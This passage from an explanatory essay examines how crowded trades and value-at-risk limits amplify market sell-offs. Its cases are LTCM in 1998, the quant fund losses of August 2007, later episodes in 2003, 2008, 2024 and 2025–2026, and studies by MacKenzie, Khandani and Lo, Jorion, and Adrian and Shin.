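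The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought LTCM's largest creditors together. On 23 September, 14 firms agreed to invest about $3.6bn in exchange for 90% of the fund, leaving the existing owners with a stake worth about $400m. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would have lost between $3bn and $5bn if it had defaulted. The new owners sold the fund's positions gradually, finishing in December 1999. They acted much like the bank that Thurner and colleagues imagined, which keeps a failed fund's shares.

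### How rivals came to hold the same trades

Other firms had been imitating Meriwether's group since its days at Salomon. In the 1980s the group made large profits from mortgage securities, which are hard to value because homeowners can repay their loans early. Richard Roll, a finance professor who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs from 1985 to 1987, told MacKenzie that less skilled firms learned from watching Salomon trade. If Salomon bought a security that their own model gave an extra yield of 0.05 points, they guessed that Salomon's model showed something like 1 point, and they adjusted their model until it gave a similar answer. These adjustments made their models more like Salomon's, though they never saw its code.

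LTCM's profits made its strategy even more popular. In January 1998 a new fund called Convergence Asset Management raised $700m in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. LTCM tried to hide its trades by placing the two halves of each with different banks, but a bank that saw one half could often guess the other. Some firms did not need to copy LTCM. Academics had written about the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell share prices before LTCM existed, and any competent trader could find it. Kaplanis called the popular positions "consensus trades".

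At first the imitators probably helped LTCM, because their purchases closed the price gaps sooner. They also left it with fewer gaps to exploit and, more seriously, fewer potential buyers in a crisis. LTCM had assumed that if spreads widened, other arbitrage traders would see a bargain and buy. By August 1998 many of those traders already owned the same positions and were losing money on them.

Most of LTCM's imitators reacted by selling. A large British bank got out of UK swap spreads early because its managers disliked the daily swings, even though the trade would probably have made money if held to the end. Hedge funds sold because their investors might leave after a loss of 15% or so, whereas LTCM had locked its investors in for three years. Some traders sold because they had reached their value-at-risk limits.

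MacKenzie calls the overlapping positions a "superportfolio". No other firm held all of LTCM's trades, but together the imitators held most of them. A firm that lost money on Russian debt might sell its UK swaps, and another firm that lost money on UK swaps might then sell its Royal Dutch and Shell position. This would explain why the premium of Royal Dutch shares over Shell rose from about 8% in 1997 to more than 17% during the crisis, although the two companies still divided the same income in the same proportions.

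### Was it only a flight to safety?

The President's Working Group offered a simpler explanation, that investors everywhere wanted safety after Russia's default and LTCM had bet on the opposite in every market. LTCM held different assets in different countries, but on this view nearly all its positions would lose money if investors began to pay more for safety and for assets that were easy to sell.

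MacKenzie tested this by looking for cases where the two explanations predict different price movements. A flight to safety should widen swap spreads in every country, because swaps are harder to sell than government bonds and depend on the health of banks. Sales by LTCM's imitators should widen spreads only where LTCM had bet that they would narrow, and should hold them down where it had bet that they would widen.

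| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | Average, June–July 1998 | Average, September 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | narrower | 0.52 points | 0.92 points | 0.40 |
| US | narrower | 0.41 points | 0.64 points | 0.23 |
| Japan | neutral overall | 0.34 points | 0.41 points | 0.07 |
| France | wider | 0.17 points | 0.23 points | 0.06 |

The pattern fits MacKenzie's account, but less closely if the rises are measured as percentages. The British spread rose by 77%, the American by 56%, the French by 35% and the Japanese by 21%. The French spread therefore rose more than the Japanese, although imitators' sales should have restrained it more.

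Index options show a similar contrast. The volatility implied by option prices rose by between 7 and 9.5 percentage points on the main American, British, French, German and Swiss indices, where LTCM had sold options, but by 4.7 points on Japan's Nikkei index, where it had sold none. LTCM also owned top-rated bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and these did much worse than lower-rated corporate bonds. If investors had simply feared default, the lower-rated bonds would have done worse.

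MacKenzie had price data for nine of LTCM's 13 main positions. All nine moved as the imitation account predicts, and five moved in ways that a flight to safety does not explain. The data came from JWM Partners, the fund that Meriwether founded after LTCM, and LTCM's partners look better if imitators were to blame rather than their own judgement. However, JWM did not control the direction in which UK and French swap spreads moved.

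A comparison with September 2001 is less convincing. Investors also rushed to safety after the 11 September attacks, but JWM Partners roughly broke even that month and no big hedge fund failed. MacKenzie's interviewees thought firms had perhaps a tenth as much money in these trades in 2001 as in 1998. However, JWM also had less leverage than LTCM, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of crowding from that of borrowing.

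### Traders who knew that LTCM was in trouble

A larger problem, which MacKenzie acknowledges, is that these tests cannot distinguish selling by imitators from selling by traders who expected LTCM to collapse. Those traders would have sold whatever they thought LTCM owned, which would have moved prices in the same way. The table compares early summer with September, when everyone knew about LTCM's losses, so the price changes could reflect either kind of selling.

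There is good evidence that such traders made September worse. On 2 September, the day of Meriwether's letter, the price of bonds that pay insurers after hurricanes fell by 20%. The risk of hurricanes had not changed, but LTCM owned some of the bonds. MacKenzie also cites Cai (2003), which found that dealers in Chicago futures tended to buy a minute or two before LTCM's broker did, apparently because they expected its orders.

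Banks could hurt the fund without trading. When the options that LTCM had sold rose in value, it had to give the buyers more collateral, and because there was little trading, a bank could defend a wide range of prices. A bank that expected LTCM to fail wanted to hold as much collateral as possible beforehand, so it chose a price near the top of the range. For a five-year option with a strike at the current level of the index, and with interest rates at zero, raising the assumed volatility from 30% to 40% adds about $80m to the price for every $1bn of shares covered.

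Eric Rosenfeld, one of LTCM's partners, estimated that unfavourable valuations of its index options cost the fund about $1bn, nearly half of its September losses. Rosenfeld was an interested party, but the President's Working Group on Financial Markets also found that many banks were trying to value LTCM's positions at what they might fetch in a liquidation.

August is harder to explain this way, because the fund lost 44% of its capital before the letter went out, and rivals had started to sell in July for reasons unrelated to LTCM. Most likely, imitators' sales and the flight to safety together caused the August losses, and news of those losses then turned LTCM's trading partners against it.

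### How much to blame on leverage

The working group's main concern was excessive leverage. MacKenzie replies that leverage made LTCM vulnerable but does not explain why prices moved as they did, much as being in the air is a condition of a plane crash but not its cause. MacKenzie adds that LTCM's leverage ratio in early 1998, about 27, matched the average of the five largest investment banks at the end of that year.

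Comparing LTCM with banks understates its risk. Banks had other sources of income and cash, and the working group judged that the fund's exposure to some market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio. If LTCM had not returned the $2.7bn to investors, it would have begun 1998 with capital of $7.5bn and leverage of about 17, and losses of $4.4bn would have left it with about $3.1bn. The September losses might also have been smaller, because its trading partners would have had less reason to expect a default.

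Leverage and imitation are complementary explanations, because each multiplies the other's effect on the feedback gain. Price impact was probably high as well, since many of the natural buyers already held the same positions.

### Why past prices gave no warning

LTCM estimated its risk from past prices. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, argues that the fund severely underestimated that risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its risks. Jorion also objects that the fund used the same estimates of how assets move together to choose its positions and to measure their risk. That method favours trades whose risk is understated in the data, so the portfolio looks safe when its risk is measured with the same data.

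Over five years of data, the correlation between LTCM's trades was usually 0.1 or less, where 0 means the trades are unrelated and 1 means they move in lockstep. LTCM knew that traders like itself would create some connection between the trades, so it allowed for error by also running its calculations with a correlation of about 0.3. In the crisis, the correlation rose to around 0.7.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a fund has 13 equally risky positions, each with volatility s and a correlation of ρ with every other, then

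portfolio volatility = s√[(1 + 12ρ)/13]

This gives 0.41s at a correlation of 0.1, 0.59s at 0.3 and 0.85s at 0.7. A rise in correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore increases the portfolio's risk by a little over 40%, even if no single trade has become riskier.

That error is serious, but far too small to explain the August loss on its own. LTCM estimated the volatility of its capital at 14.5% a year, or about 4% a month. Raising the monthly figure by 40% gives about 6%, but the fund lost 44% that month. Individual trades must also have moved much further than the model implied. For the US swap spread, LTCM assumed a standard deviation of 0.15 points a year, or about 0.07 points over two and a half months. The spread actually rose by more than three times that between early summer and September.

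Jorion's criticism seems to call for a longer price history, which would have included the shocks of 1987 and raised the estimates. It still would not have shown what happens when so many firms leave convergence trades together, because so many firms had never been in them before. Money was flowing into these trades for most of the five years that LTCM's data covered. The gaps tended to close, each for its own reasons, and the correlations did not reflect the danger of a common exit.

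LTCM would have needed to know its rivals' positions to see how many of them held the same trades. Comparing the firms' software would have revealed much less, because they used different models and many of the price gaps were visible without a sophisticated one. Regulators were no better placed to see the overlap, and GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) criticised them for continuing to focus on individual firms and markets while neglecting the connections between them.

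## The losses of quantitative equity funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful hedge funds that choose shares by computer suffered record losses, although the US stock market ended the week about 1.5% higher. These funds had aimed to make money whether the market rose or fell. Newspapers reported that they had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. An important fund at Renaissance Technologies had lost 8.7%, Highbridge Statistical Opportunities 18% and Tykhe Capital's largest fund about 20%. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week, and Goldman Sachs and outside investors then put $3bn into it.

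### How a market-neutral fund works

A market-neutral equity fund bets that some shares will do better than others. It ranks shares by characteristics, known as factors, that have been associated with high returns in the past. Value factors rank companies higher if their shares are cheap relative to their book value (assets minus debts), earnings or cash flow. Momentum factors rank companies higher if their share price or earnings have recently risen. The fund buys the shares at the top of the ranking and sells short an equal value of those at the bottom. If the whole market falls by 5%, the fund loses on the shares it owns but gains about as much on those it has shorted.

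The difference in return between the two groups is usually small, so funds magnify it with leverage. For this kind of fund, leverage is the value of the shares it owns plus the value of those it has shorted, divided by its capital. A fund with $25m of capital that owns $100m of shares and has shorted another $100m has leverage of 8. If the shares it owns return 1 percentage point more than the ones it has shorted, it makes $1m, or 4% of its capital.

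### A simulated fund

Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that such a fund might have used. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and shorts the previous day's winners, according to the formula

ωᵢ,ₜ = −(1/N)(Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − Rₘ,ₜ₋₁)

Here ωᵢ,ₜ is the amount invested in share i on day t, N is the number of shares, Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the share's return the day before and Rₘ,ₜ₋₁ is the average return of all N shares that day. Suppose four shares returned +3%, +1%, −1% and −3% yesterday. The average is zero, so for every $100 of shares it buys today, the strategy puts $75 into the share that fell by 3% and $25 into the one that fell by 1%. It also shorts $75 of the share that rose by 3% and $25 of the one that rose by 1%.

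This contrarian strategy makes money when prices partly reverse the next day. They often do, since some of the previous day's losers fell only because somebody was in a hurry to sell. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, as they may if a large investor needs several days to sell. Its losses can therefore be a sign of a large, unannounced sale.

The strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. These figures don't deduct trading costs, which would have been heavy. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to more competition, better trading technology and calmer markets. By the start of 2007, the long/short equity and market-neutral funds in one industry database managed more than $160bn.

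Investors still expected the old returns. The strategy earned 0.57% in 1998 with leverage of 2, but it would have needed leverage of almost 8 to earn as much in 2006, and almost 9 in 2007. These figures are hypothetical and do not record how much funds actually borrowed.

### Five days in August

Khandani and Lo applied leverage of 8, the figure for 2006, to the week of the losses:

| Day in August 2007 | Contrarian strategy, leverage of 2 | Contrarian strategy, leverage of 8 | S&P 500 |
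|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The strategy's loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations and its gain on Friday was 11.4, based on its volatility in 2006. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Events that rare should never happen in a fund's lifetime, so Khandani and Lo conclude that the risk estimates were wrong. Like LTCM's estimates in 1998, they were based on past prices, from a period when funds had not exited these trades together.

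Funds that cut their positions during the week did much worse than those that kept them. With daily compounding, a fund that maintained leverage of 8 throughout lost 5.5%. Halving its positions on Thursday evening would have increased the loss to about 15%, and closing them would have increased it to about 24%.

### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that the losses began when somebody rapidly closed one or more large market-neutral portfolios. This meant selling the shares owned, which lowered their prices, and buying back the shares sold short, which raised theirs. Any fund with a similar portfolio lost money on both its holdings and its short positions.

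Those losses forced more trading. Suppose lenders would not let the fund with $25m of capital exceed its leverage of 8. On Tuesday it lost $1.16m, and its remaining $23.84m could support positions of about $191m. Its positions were still worth roughly $200m, so it had to sell about $4.6m of the shares it owned and buy back about $4.6m of the ones it had shorted. It traded eight dollars of shares for each dollar it lost, in the direction that hurt similar funds most. Because the purchases were as large as the sales, the index hardly moved, and anyone watching only the index would have seen nothing wrong on Tuesday or Wednesday.

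The index did fall on Thursday. Khandani and Lo suspect that ordinary share funds had also begun to reduce their risk. Another possible explanation is that the French bank BNP Paribas had just stopped withdrawals from three funds with mortgage investments.

The pattern of losses by company size supports the hypothesis. Khandani and Lo sorted shares into ten groups, from the smallest companies to the largest, and ran the strategy in each. From Tuesday to Thursday it lost about 9% in the fourth, fifth and eighth groups but only 3.5% in the largest group, and it gained 2.5% in the smallest. Large quantitative funds had good reason to prefer medium-sized companies, since shares in the smallest were too hard to trade in large amounts and those in the largest offered little profit.

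Friday's rebound is also evidence of forced selling. Prices moved most of the way back within days. If investors had changed their minds about what the shares were worth, prices would probably have stayed at their new levels.

Nobody has publicly identified the first seller. Khandani and Lo think it was probably a firm that also held mortgage investments and sold shares because they were the easiest thing to sell. The timing fits, since such a firm would have finished valuing its July losses in the first days of August. But Khandani and Lo accept that several managers may instead have decided to take less risk, without realising how many others held the same shares. In their first paper, they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened. A year later they withdrew this and wrote that even the firms involved may not have fully understood it.

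Losses in other markets had not always spread to shares. On the day in August 1998 when LTCM lost $550m, the simulated strategy made 1%. Khandani and Lo suggest that in 1998 fewer firms combined bond and share trading than in 2007, less money was in quantitative share strategies, and funds used less leverage. In support of the first point, the correlation between the returns of multi-strategy funds and long/short equity funds was almost 0.7 higher in 2001–2007 than in 1994–2000, in absolute terms. But some of that rise may have come from both kinds of fund owning more shares.

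### Five factor portfolios and a market maker

The contrarian strategy uses only the previous day's returns, but many of the funds that lost money ranked companies by value and momentum. In a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) therefore simulated five factor portfolios. Three used value factors, which were book value, earnings and cash flow, each relative to price. The fourth used price momentum, the share's return over the past year excluding the latest month. The fifth used earnings momentum, the growth in quarterly earnings relative to its usual variation. Every month, each portfolio bought the top tenth of the 1,500 companies in a broad US index and shorted the bottom tenth.

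The value portfolios began to lose money in early July. These losses could have come from tighter credit rather than from funds selling, because cheap shares often belong to companies in financial trouble, which tighter credit hurts most. Trading volumes are better evidence of selling. If funds were closing factor portfolios, shares at the top and bottom of the rankings should have traded more heavily than those in the middle. In early August, a share's position in the five rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in turnover between companies, compared with less than 5% at any time before July.

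The price momentum portfolio was drifting downwards by 7 August and, with leverage of 8, would have lost about 31% over the next two days. Khandani and Lo write that leverage of between 4 and 10 was common among quantitative funds. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five portfolios were within 2% of their value on the morning of the 8th. Because they held the same shares throughout, their recovery is stronger evidence of forced selling than that of the contrarian strategy, which chose new shares each day.

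Khandani and Lo also simulated a market maker, a trader who makes money by buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. Every five minutes, it bought the tenth of shares that had done worst in the previous five minutes, shorted the tenth that had done best, and closed the positions five minutes later. It lost money when prices kept moving in one direction, so its results helped to date the selling:

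- **Wednesday 1 August, 10.45am to 11.30am.** The portfolios based on book value and earnings fell while the other three rose slightly. The seller was probably betting on the first two factors and against the rest.
- **Monday 6 August, from the opening to about 1pm.** The market maker lost money over the whole day on the extreme shares of all five rankings, and most of all on financial companies. The seller was probably betting on book value, cash flow and price momentum, and against earnings and earnings momentum.

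Khandani and Lo found these times partly by looking at charts, so the times are less precise than they seem. The two portfolios share only two bets, for book value and against earnings momentum, and may have belonged to different firms.

On 8 August the simulated market maker lost an average of 0.19% on each five-minute trade, after gaining 0.04% to 0.07% on the first three days of the month. Khandani and Lo infer that real market makers saw similar losses and withdrew, leaving the remaining sellers with fewer buyers. By 2007 many market makers were hedge funds, which, unlike the specialists on the New York Stock Exchange, had no duty to keep trading. The simulation shows only why market makers might have left. Price impact is some evidence that they did, because it rose further on 10 August and stayed high for another week.

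Traders with enough capital to hold their positions could earn a lot. A version of the strategy that set up its positions after the close on 8 August lost 4% the next day but was up 8.2% after five days, without extra leverage.

### Why separately built models chose the same shares

Quantitative funds searched much the same price histories and company accounts for patterns that predict returns, so they found the same few, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do well. Academics had published most of these patterns by the 1990s. Many funds also controlled their risks with software from the same suppliers, including MSCI Barra, Northfield and APT, which pushed their portfolios further towards the same factors. The funds guarded their models closely, and there is no evidence that they copied one another's code.

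The funds also all sought steady returns that did not depend on the market, from shares they could trade in large amounts. This narrowed the choice of shares even for managers who had found different patterns. Their holdings also overlapped with those of traditional stock pickers, who looked at many of the same ratios. "130/30" funds, which own shares worth 130% of their capital and short shares worth 30%, had about $75bn and tended to short the same companies as the hedge funds.

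Khandani and Lo use a thought experiment to show that a shared strategy can cause losses whatever its merits. Suppose several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. The rule is meaningless, but if one fund has to close its portfolio quickly, all the others will lose money. The loss depends on how much the portfolios overlap and how fast the first fund closes its own.

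### Crowded trades in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds suffered similar but slower losses in the summer of 2025. Goldman Sachs, which lends to many hedge funds and can see their trades, estimated that quantitative equity managers lost 4.2% between June and late July. US shares rose by about 8% over the same period, and stock pickers did not have similar losses. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) traces the losses to a rally in unprofitable and heavily shorted companies, which quantitative funds tended to bet against. Shares that were both heavily shorted and volatile rose by more than the two characteristics would predict separately, as one would expect if funds were rushing to buy back the same shorts. MSCI did not have the funds' holdings, so this explanation too is an inference.

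Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) also reported, citing Goldman Sachs, that funds lost money trying to exit crowded short positions. They recovered about 30% of their July losses in the last week of the month, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). In October 2025, momentum trades reversed, and a $20bn Renaissance fund reportedly lost about 15% in ten days (Hedgeweek, *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds*).

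Systematic funds lost money again in 2026. Their average return for the year fell from 14.4% to 10.8% between 22 June and early July (Mackenzie and Cooper, *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*). In October, investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and the losses spread to other kinds of fund. On 22 October, stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy firms all lost more than 1% on the same day for the first time since the Covid pandemic. Systematic funds lost 1.3% (The Business Times, *Hedge funds log widest daily drawdown since Covid in stock rout*). According to Zhen and Sen, in *Hedge fund returns worsen this week as tech selloff deepens*, losses on crowded AI-linked trades forced funds to reduce their positions.

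October 2026 resembles August 2007 less than the summer of 2025 does, because the whole market was falling in October. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost 2.9% on 22 October, and cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026) reports a one-day drop of 6.4% soon after the month ended. Many funds would have lost money on their technology shares even if no other fund had owned them, but crowding probably made the losses worse. Hedge funds closed positions in October at the fastest pace in more than a decade, and Goldman Sachs believed this had added to the turbulence, according to Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026).

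### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

After August 2007, Goldman Sachs's asset management arm wrote that there had been no obvious early warning signs. Khandani and Lo later found some. By 26 July, their measure of price impact was about 50% higher than at the start of the month. In their first paper, they also identified a slower sign in hedge funds' monthly returns. When a fund's assets are hard to sell, good months tend to follow good months because prices adjust slowly. This tendency had been growing among long/short equity funds since 2000, so it pointed to a problem but not to when the problem would matter.

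MSCI sells a crowding score that is meant to help with this. One component measures how closely the shares at the two ends of a factor ranking move together, after allowing for the market and other common influences, since funds that trade the same shares push their prices in the same direction. In the summer of 2025 this correlation fell for momentum, profitability and two other factors, which MSCI reads as a sign that funds were leaving crowded positions. However, it fell during the losses, not before them. The measure also averages over the previous 63 trading days, while the episode lasted 38, so it would have been slow to reflect the change. MSCI says it made its analysis with the benefit of hindsight and does not claim that the score gave a warning in May.

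In 2026, investors knew about the crowding months before the worst losses. In July, Goldman Sachs' *Are hedge funds still bullish on AI stocks* called hedge funds' record selling of technology shares a "healthy reset" amid crowded trades. Three months later, funds were again losing money on crowded technology trades.

Even a reliable warning might not have persuaded funds to leave crowded trades. Khandani and Lo point out that all funds would be safer if they all reduced their leverage, but each would earn more by keeping its own leverage high while the others cut theirs. A manager who leaves a year too early may also lose investors to rivals who stay.

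## Value-at-risk limits that force many banks to sell together

The quantitative funds of August 2007 sold together because they owned the same shares. Banks can also sell together because they limit their risk with the same measure, value-at-risk (VaR). A bank with a one-day VaR of $10m at the 99% level should lose more than $10m on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how far losses will exceed $10m on those days.

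*VaRショックについて* ("On the VaR shock"; Hattori, 2023) reports that J.P. Morgan developed value-at-risk (VaR) after its chairman tired of long daily risk reports and asked for a simple measure that covered the whole portfolio. Other banks soon adopted it. *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2007) reports that the share of banks and securities firms disclosing VaR figures in a regulators' sample rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% in 2001. From January 1998, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses.

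### From a limit to a sale

If daily returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, then

VaR = zσP

Here P is the value of the position, σ its daily volatility and z the number of standard deviations for the chosen level, which is 2.33 at 99%. A limit on VaR is therefore also a limit on the size of the position:

maximum P = limit / (zσ)

With a value-at-risk limit of $10m and daily volatility of 1%, the largest position a trader can hold is $10m/(2.33 × 0.01), or about $429m. If volatility rises to 2%, the maximum drops to about $215m. A trader who was at the limit has to sell half the position, even if it has not lost any money.

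Volatility usually rises when prices fall. Higher volatility pushes banks over their VaR limits, so they sell, which lowers prices and raises volatility again. Selling reduces a bank's own VaR but increases the VaR of every other bank that holds the asset.

The feedback gain g understates this loop because it assumes firms return to the same leverage after a loss. In the earlier example of firms with $100bn of assets and leverage of 5, a 1% fall in the price forced sales of $4bn. If the fall also raises measured volatility by a twentieth, a VaR limit tied to the firms' equity lowers the permitted leverage to 5/1.05, or about 4.76. With their remaining equity of $19bn, they can hold only $90.5bn of their $99bn of assets, so they have to sell $8.5bn, more than twice as much.

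How quickly a limit forces sales depends on how the bank estimates volatility. Suppose volatility has been 1% and the price then falls by 5% in one day. If the bank gives equal weight to each of the last 250 days, its estimate rises to 1.05%, and the maximum position drops from $429m to $410m. The price drop has already reduced the bank's position to $408m, so it has nothing to sell. If the bank instead gives the latest day 6% of the weight, its estimate rises to 1.56%, the maximum drops to $275m and it has to sell $133m, about a third of its position.

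The Basel rules of 1998 required banks to use the same VaR forecasts in managing their trading. They also required at least a year of data and ruled out formulas that relied so heavily on the most recent days, which slowed the sales but did not prevent them. If each day were weighted equally, three months of 2% volatility would still lower the maximum to about $324m.

The loop also depends on most banks being on the same side of the market. A bank that has sold the asset short reduces its VaR by buying. If there were as many short sellers as owners, they could trade with one another with little effect on the price.

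### Why exposure builds up in calm markets

If volatility falls from 1% to 0.5%, the $10m VaR limit permits a position of $858m. The bank can double its holdings without raising its reported VaR, and nobody there has to decide to take more risk. If it does double them, it has to sell half the position when volatility returns to 1%.

A bank that leaves the extra room under its limit unused will probably earn less than its rivals while the calm lasts. Buying by many banks may also support prices and so prolong the calm. Danielsson (2002) argues in *The Emperor has no clothes* that statistics from stable periods are a poor guide to a crisis, because market data depend on how people in the market behave. LTCM's risk estimates also relied on statistics from stable periods.

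### The warnings of 2000 and 2001

Persaud (2000), then head of research at State Street Bank, argued in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* that investors tend to copy one another in the short run and that risk management based on market prices can make this more dangerous. The paper questioned the official view that such risk management would make finance safer. According to Institutional Investor's *mass in motion*, a small rise in an asset's volatility may lead a few banks with large holdings to start selling, and banks tend to react together because many follow the same risk guidelines.

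In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (May 2001), Daníelsson, Embrechts and five colleagues raised a similar objection to the Basel Committee's plan to tie capital requirements more closely to measured risk. They complained that the committee had ignored endogenous risk. They warned that the rules would lead banks to make the same investment decisions in a crisis, and that VaR could "induce crashes when they would not otherwise occur".

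Banks can end up selling together without copying one another. *Balance sheet capacity and endogenous risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011) models a market in which every bank obeys a value-at-risk limit, and the amount of assets the banks can hold together depends on their total capital. When losses reduce that capital, price volatility and the return investors demand for bearing it change for everyone.

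These models do not predict that VaR limits always make markets less stable. A discussant of Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's work noted that the feedback arises only over a middle range of holdings, and wanted to see whether the model could match the size of the then-recent crisis. In *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, Samiri (2024) finds that a VaR rule amplifies economic shocks by making the risk premium on bank loans vary with the business cycle. But banks' leverage may rise or fall, depending on how the shock affects expected defaults, credit demand and banks' balance sheets.

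### Whether American banks moved together

Persaud and others blamed VaR limits for some of the turmoil in 1998, when LTCM collapsed. Jorion tested this claim on 11 large US banks, using their quarterly reports to the Federal Reserve. If the banks held similar positions, their VaR-based capital charges should have risen and fallen together, and so should their trading revenues.

Changes in the 11 banks' charges were almost uncorrelated between 1998 and 2003. The correlation between two banks averaged −0.033, and only one of the 55 pairs had a statistically significant correlation. Trading revenues between 1995 and 2003 had an average correlation of 0.163. The main exception was JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, which had the largest trading operations and a revenue correlation of 0.709. Because these two banks owned 69% of the group's trading assets, their similarity matters more for prices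 than the differences among the other nine.

The data on capital charges are weaker evidence than they seem. The banks' total charge rose by only 4.5% in the third quarter of 1998, which Jorion took as a sign that VaR had not jumped. But if volatility doubles and a bank at its limit halves its position, its VaR stays the same, and Jorion accepted that the banks might have cut their positions in this way. The figures were also quarterly, so several days of heavy selling might not show up in them, and they covered too few years to show whether correlations were higher in extreme conditions.

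Jorion's stronger evidence is that the official capital charge left banks plenty of room. He cites Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), who compared VaR with daily trading results at six US banks between January 1998 and March 2000. At four of them, the average VaR was between 1.6 and 3 times the loss the bank exceeded on 1% of days. Market risk also accounted for only about 2% of large banks' total capital requirement. A rise in the charge would rarely have forced such banks to sell. Their internal limits on individual traders may have been much tighter, but Jorion had no data on those.

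### Japanese government bonds in 2003

In what traders called the "VaR shock" of 2003, the yield on ten-year Japanese government bonds rose from about 0.4% in June to 1.6% in September. A rise that large lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 12%. According to research quoted in Macrosynergy's *Quantitative easing and "VaR shocks"*, the standard deviation of daily yield changes, measured over 60 days, rose from 0.02 percentage points to more than 0.07. If a bank had calculated its VaR over the same 60-day window, the largest position its limit allowed would have shrunk by about 70%.

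Japan's large city banks had been adding to their government bond holdings, but cut them in June, August and September. Smaller regional banks barely changed theirs. The regional banks faced the same prices, so either their limits were looser or they were further below them. Some banks also reduced their risk with interest-rate swaps, which the figures for bond holdings don't include.

Hattori doubts that the banks' overall VaR rose. Japanese share prices were rising as bond prices fell, so the banks' gains on shares offset part of their losses on bonds. VaR for shares and bonds together may even have fallen, though VaR for bonds alone would have risen sharply. VaR limits could therefore have forced the sales if banks applied them to their bond desks separately, but probably not if they applied them only to the whole portfolio.

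Other factors may also explain the sell-off. Many banks had stop-loss rules, which require a sale after a loss of a certain size, regardless of VaR. Some investors also lost confidence that the Bank of Japan would support the market with purchases. Yields were rising abroad too, and economists at the Bank of Japan found that Japanese yields followed American ones closely in June and July but much less in late August and September. They attributed the later rise to domestic causes, including banks' efforts to protect themselves against higher interest rates. If VaR limits drove any part of the sell-off, it was probably this later rise.

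On 27 and 28 August the Bank of Japan lent banks a total of ¥2tn for about nine months, longer than in any earlier operation of this kind. A bank could use the money to buy medium-term bonds without worrying that its borrowing costs would soon rise. The central bank made two more such loans in September, and yields then came down.

### Leverage and VaR in the crisis of 2008

The best statistical evidence for a link between VaR and selling comes from Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, who studied eight of the largest US banks and securities dealers. They started from a simple rule, under which a bank keeps its equity equal to its VaR. If v is the VaR per dollar of assets, the rule implies

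leverage = 1/v

so leverage halves when v doubles.

During the crisis, VaR per dollar of assets (v) rose by more than five of its pre-2007 standard deviations. Leverage fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. As the rule predicts, VaR as a share of equity barely changed, because the banks had cut their assets enough to offset the extra risk per dollar.

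Outside the crisis, the rule described banks' behaviour less well. In regressions for the five investment banks in the group, a doubling of v was associated with a 23% to 28% fall in leverage, rather than the 50% fall the rule implies. The eight banks did not follow the rule closely in the first months of the crisis either. Their average leverage rose slightly until Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008.

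Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because a bank's assets are used to calculate both leverage and v. If a bank sells assets that carry little market risk, its leverage falls and v rises, even though its VaR has hardly changed.

The timing also casts doubt on whether the limits caused the sales. Banks estimated VaR from past prices, so it reacted late. The volatility implied by options on the banks' own shares peaked in December 2008, but v did not peak until June 2009, well after the steepest fall in leverage. Banks were probably selling in response to something that reacted faster than reported VaR.

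The delay also made losses above VaR more common. If a bank still calculates VaR using daily volatility of 1% when the true figure is 2%, it should lose more than its VaR on about 12% of days, or 30 days a year instead of two or three. These breaches could raise a bank's capital requirement, though they did not oblige it to sell. Under the rules in force since 1998, regulators set the requirement by multiplying the bank's average VaR by at least three. The multiplier began to rise at the fifth breach in a year and reached four at the tenth. A bank that had just lost money on its positions could therefore need a third more capital to keep them.

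### The turmoil of August 2024

On Monday 5 August 2024, Japan's TOPIX share index fell by 12%. The VIX, which measures the volatility implied by options on US shares, briefly rose above 60, a level last seen during the Covid-19 crisis. By Friday, US shares had recovered the week's losses and Japanese shares had recovered most of theirs. *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, Bank for International Settlements, 2024) attributes much of the movement to investors who had to reduce their leverage.

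Many of these investors had carry trades, in which they borrowed yen at low interest rates and invested in currencies that paid more. A carry trade earns a small, steady profit until the borrowed currency rises sharply. Investors often judge it by the difference in interest rates divided by the expected volatility of the exchange rate, so it looks better in calm markets, when VaR limits also permit larger positions. This ratio peaked for the yen in early 2024. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that yen-funded trades totalled roughly $250bn before the turmoil, and think this figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

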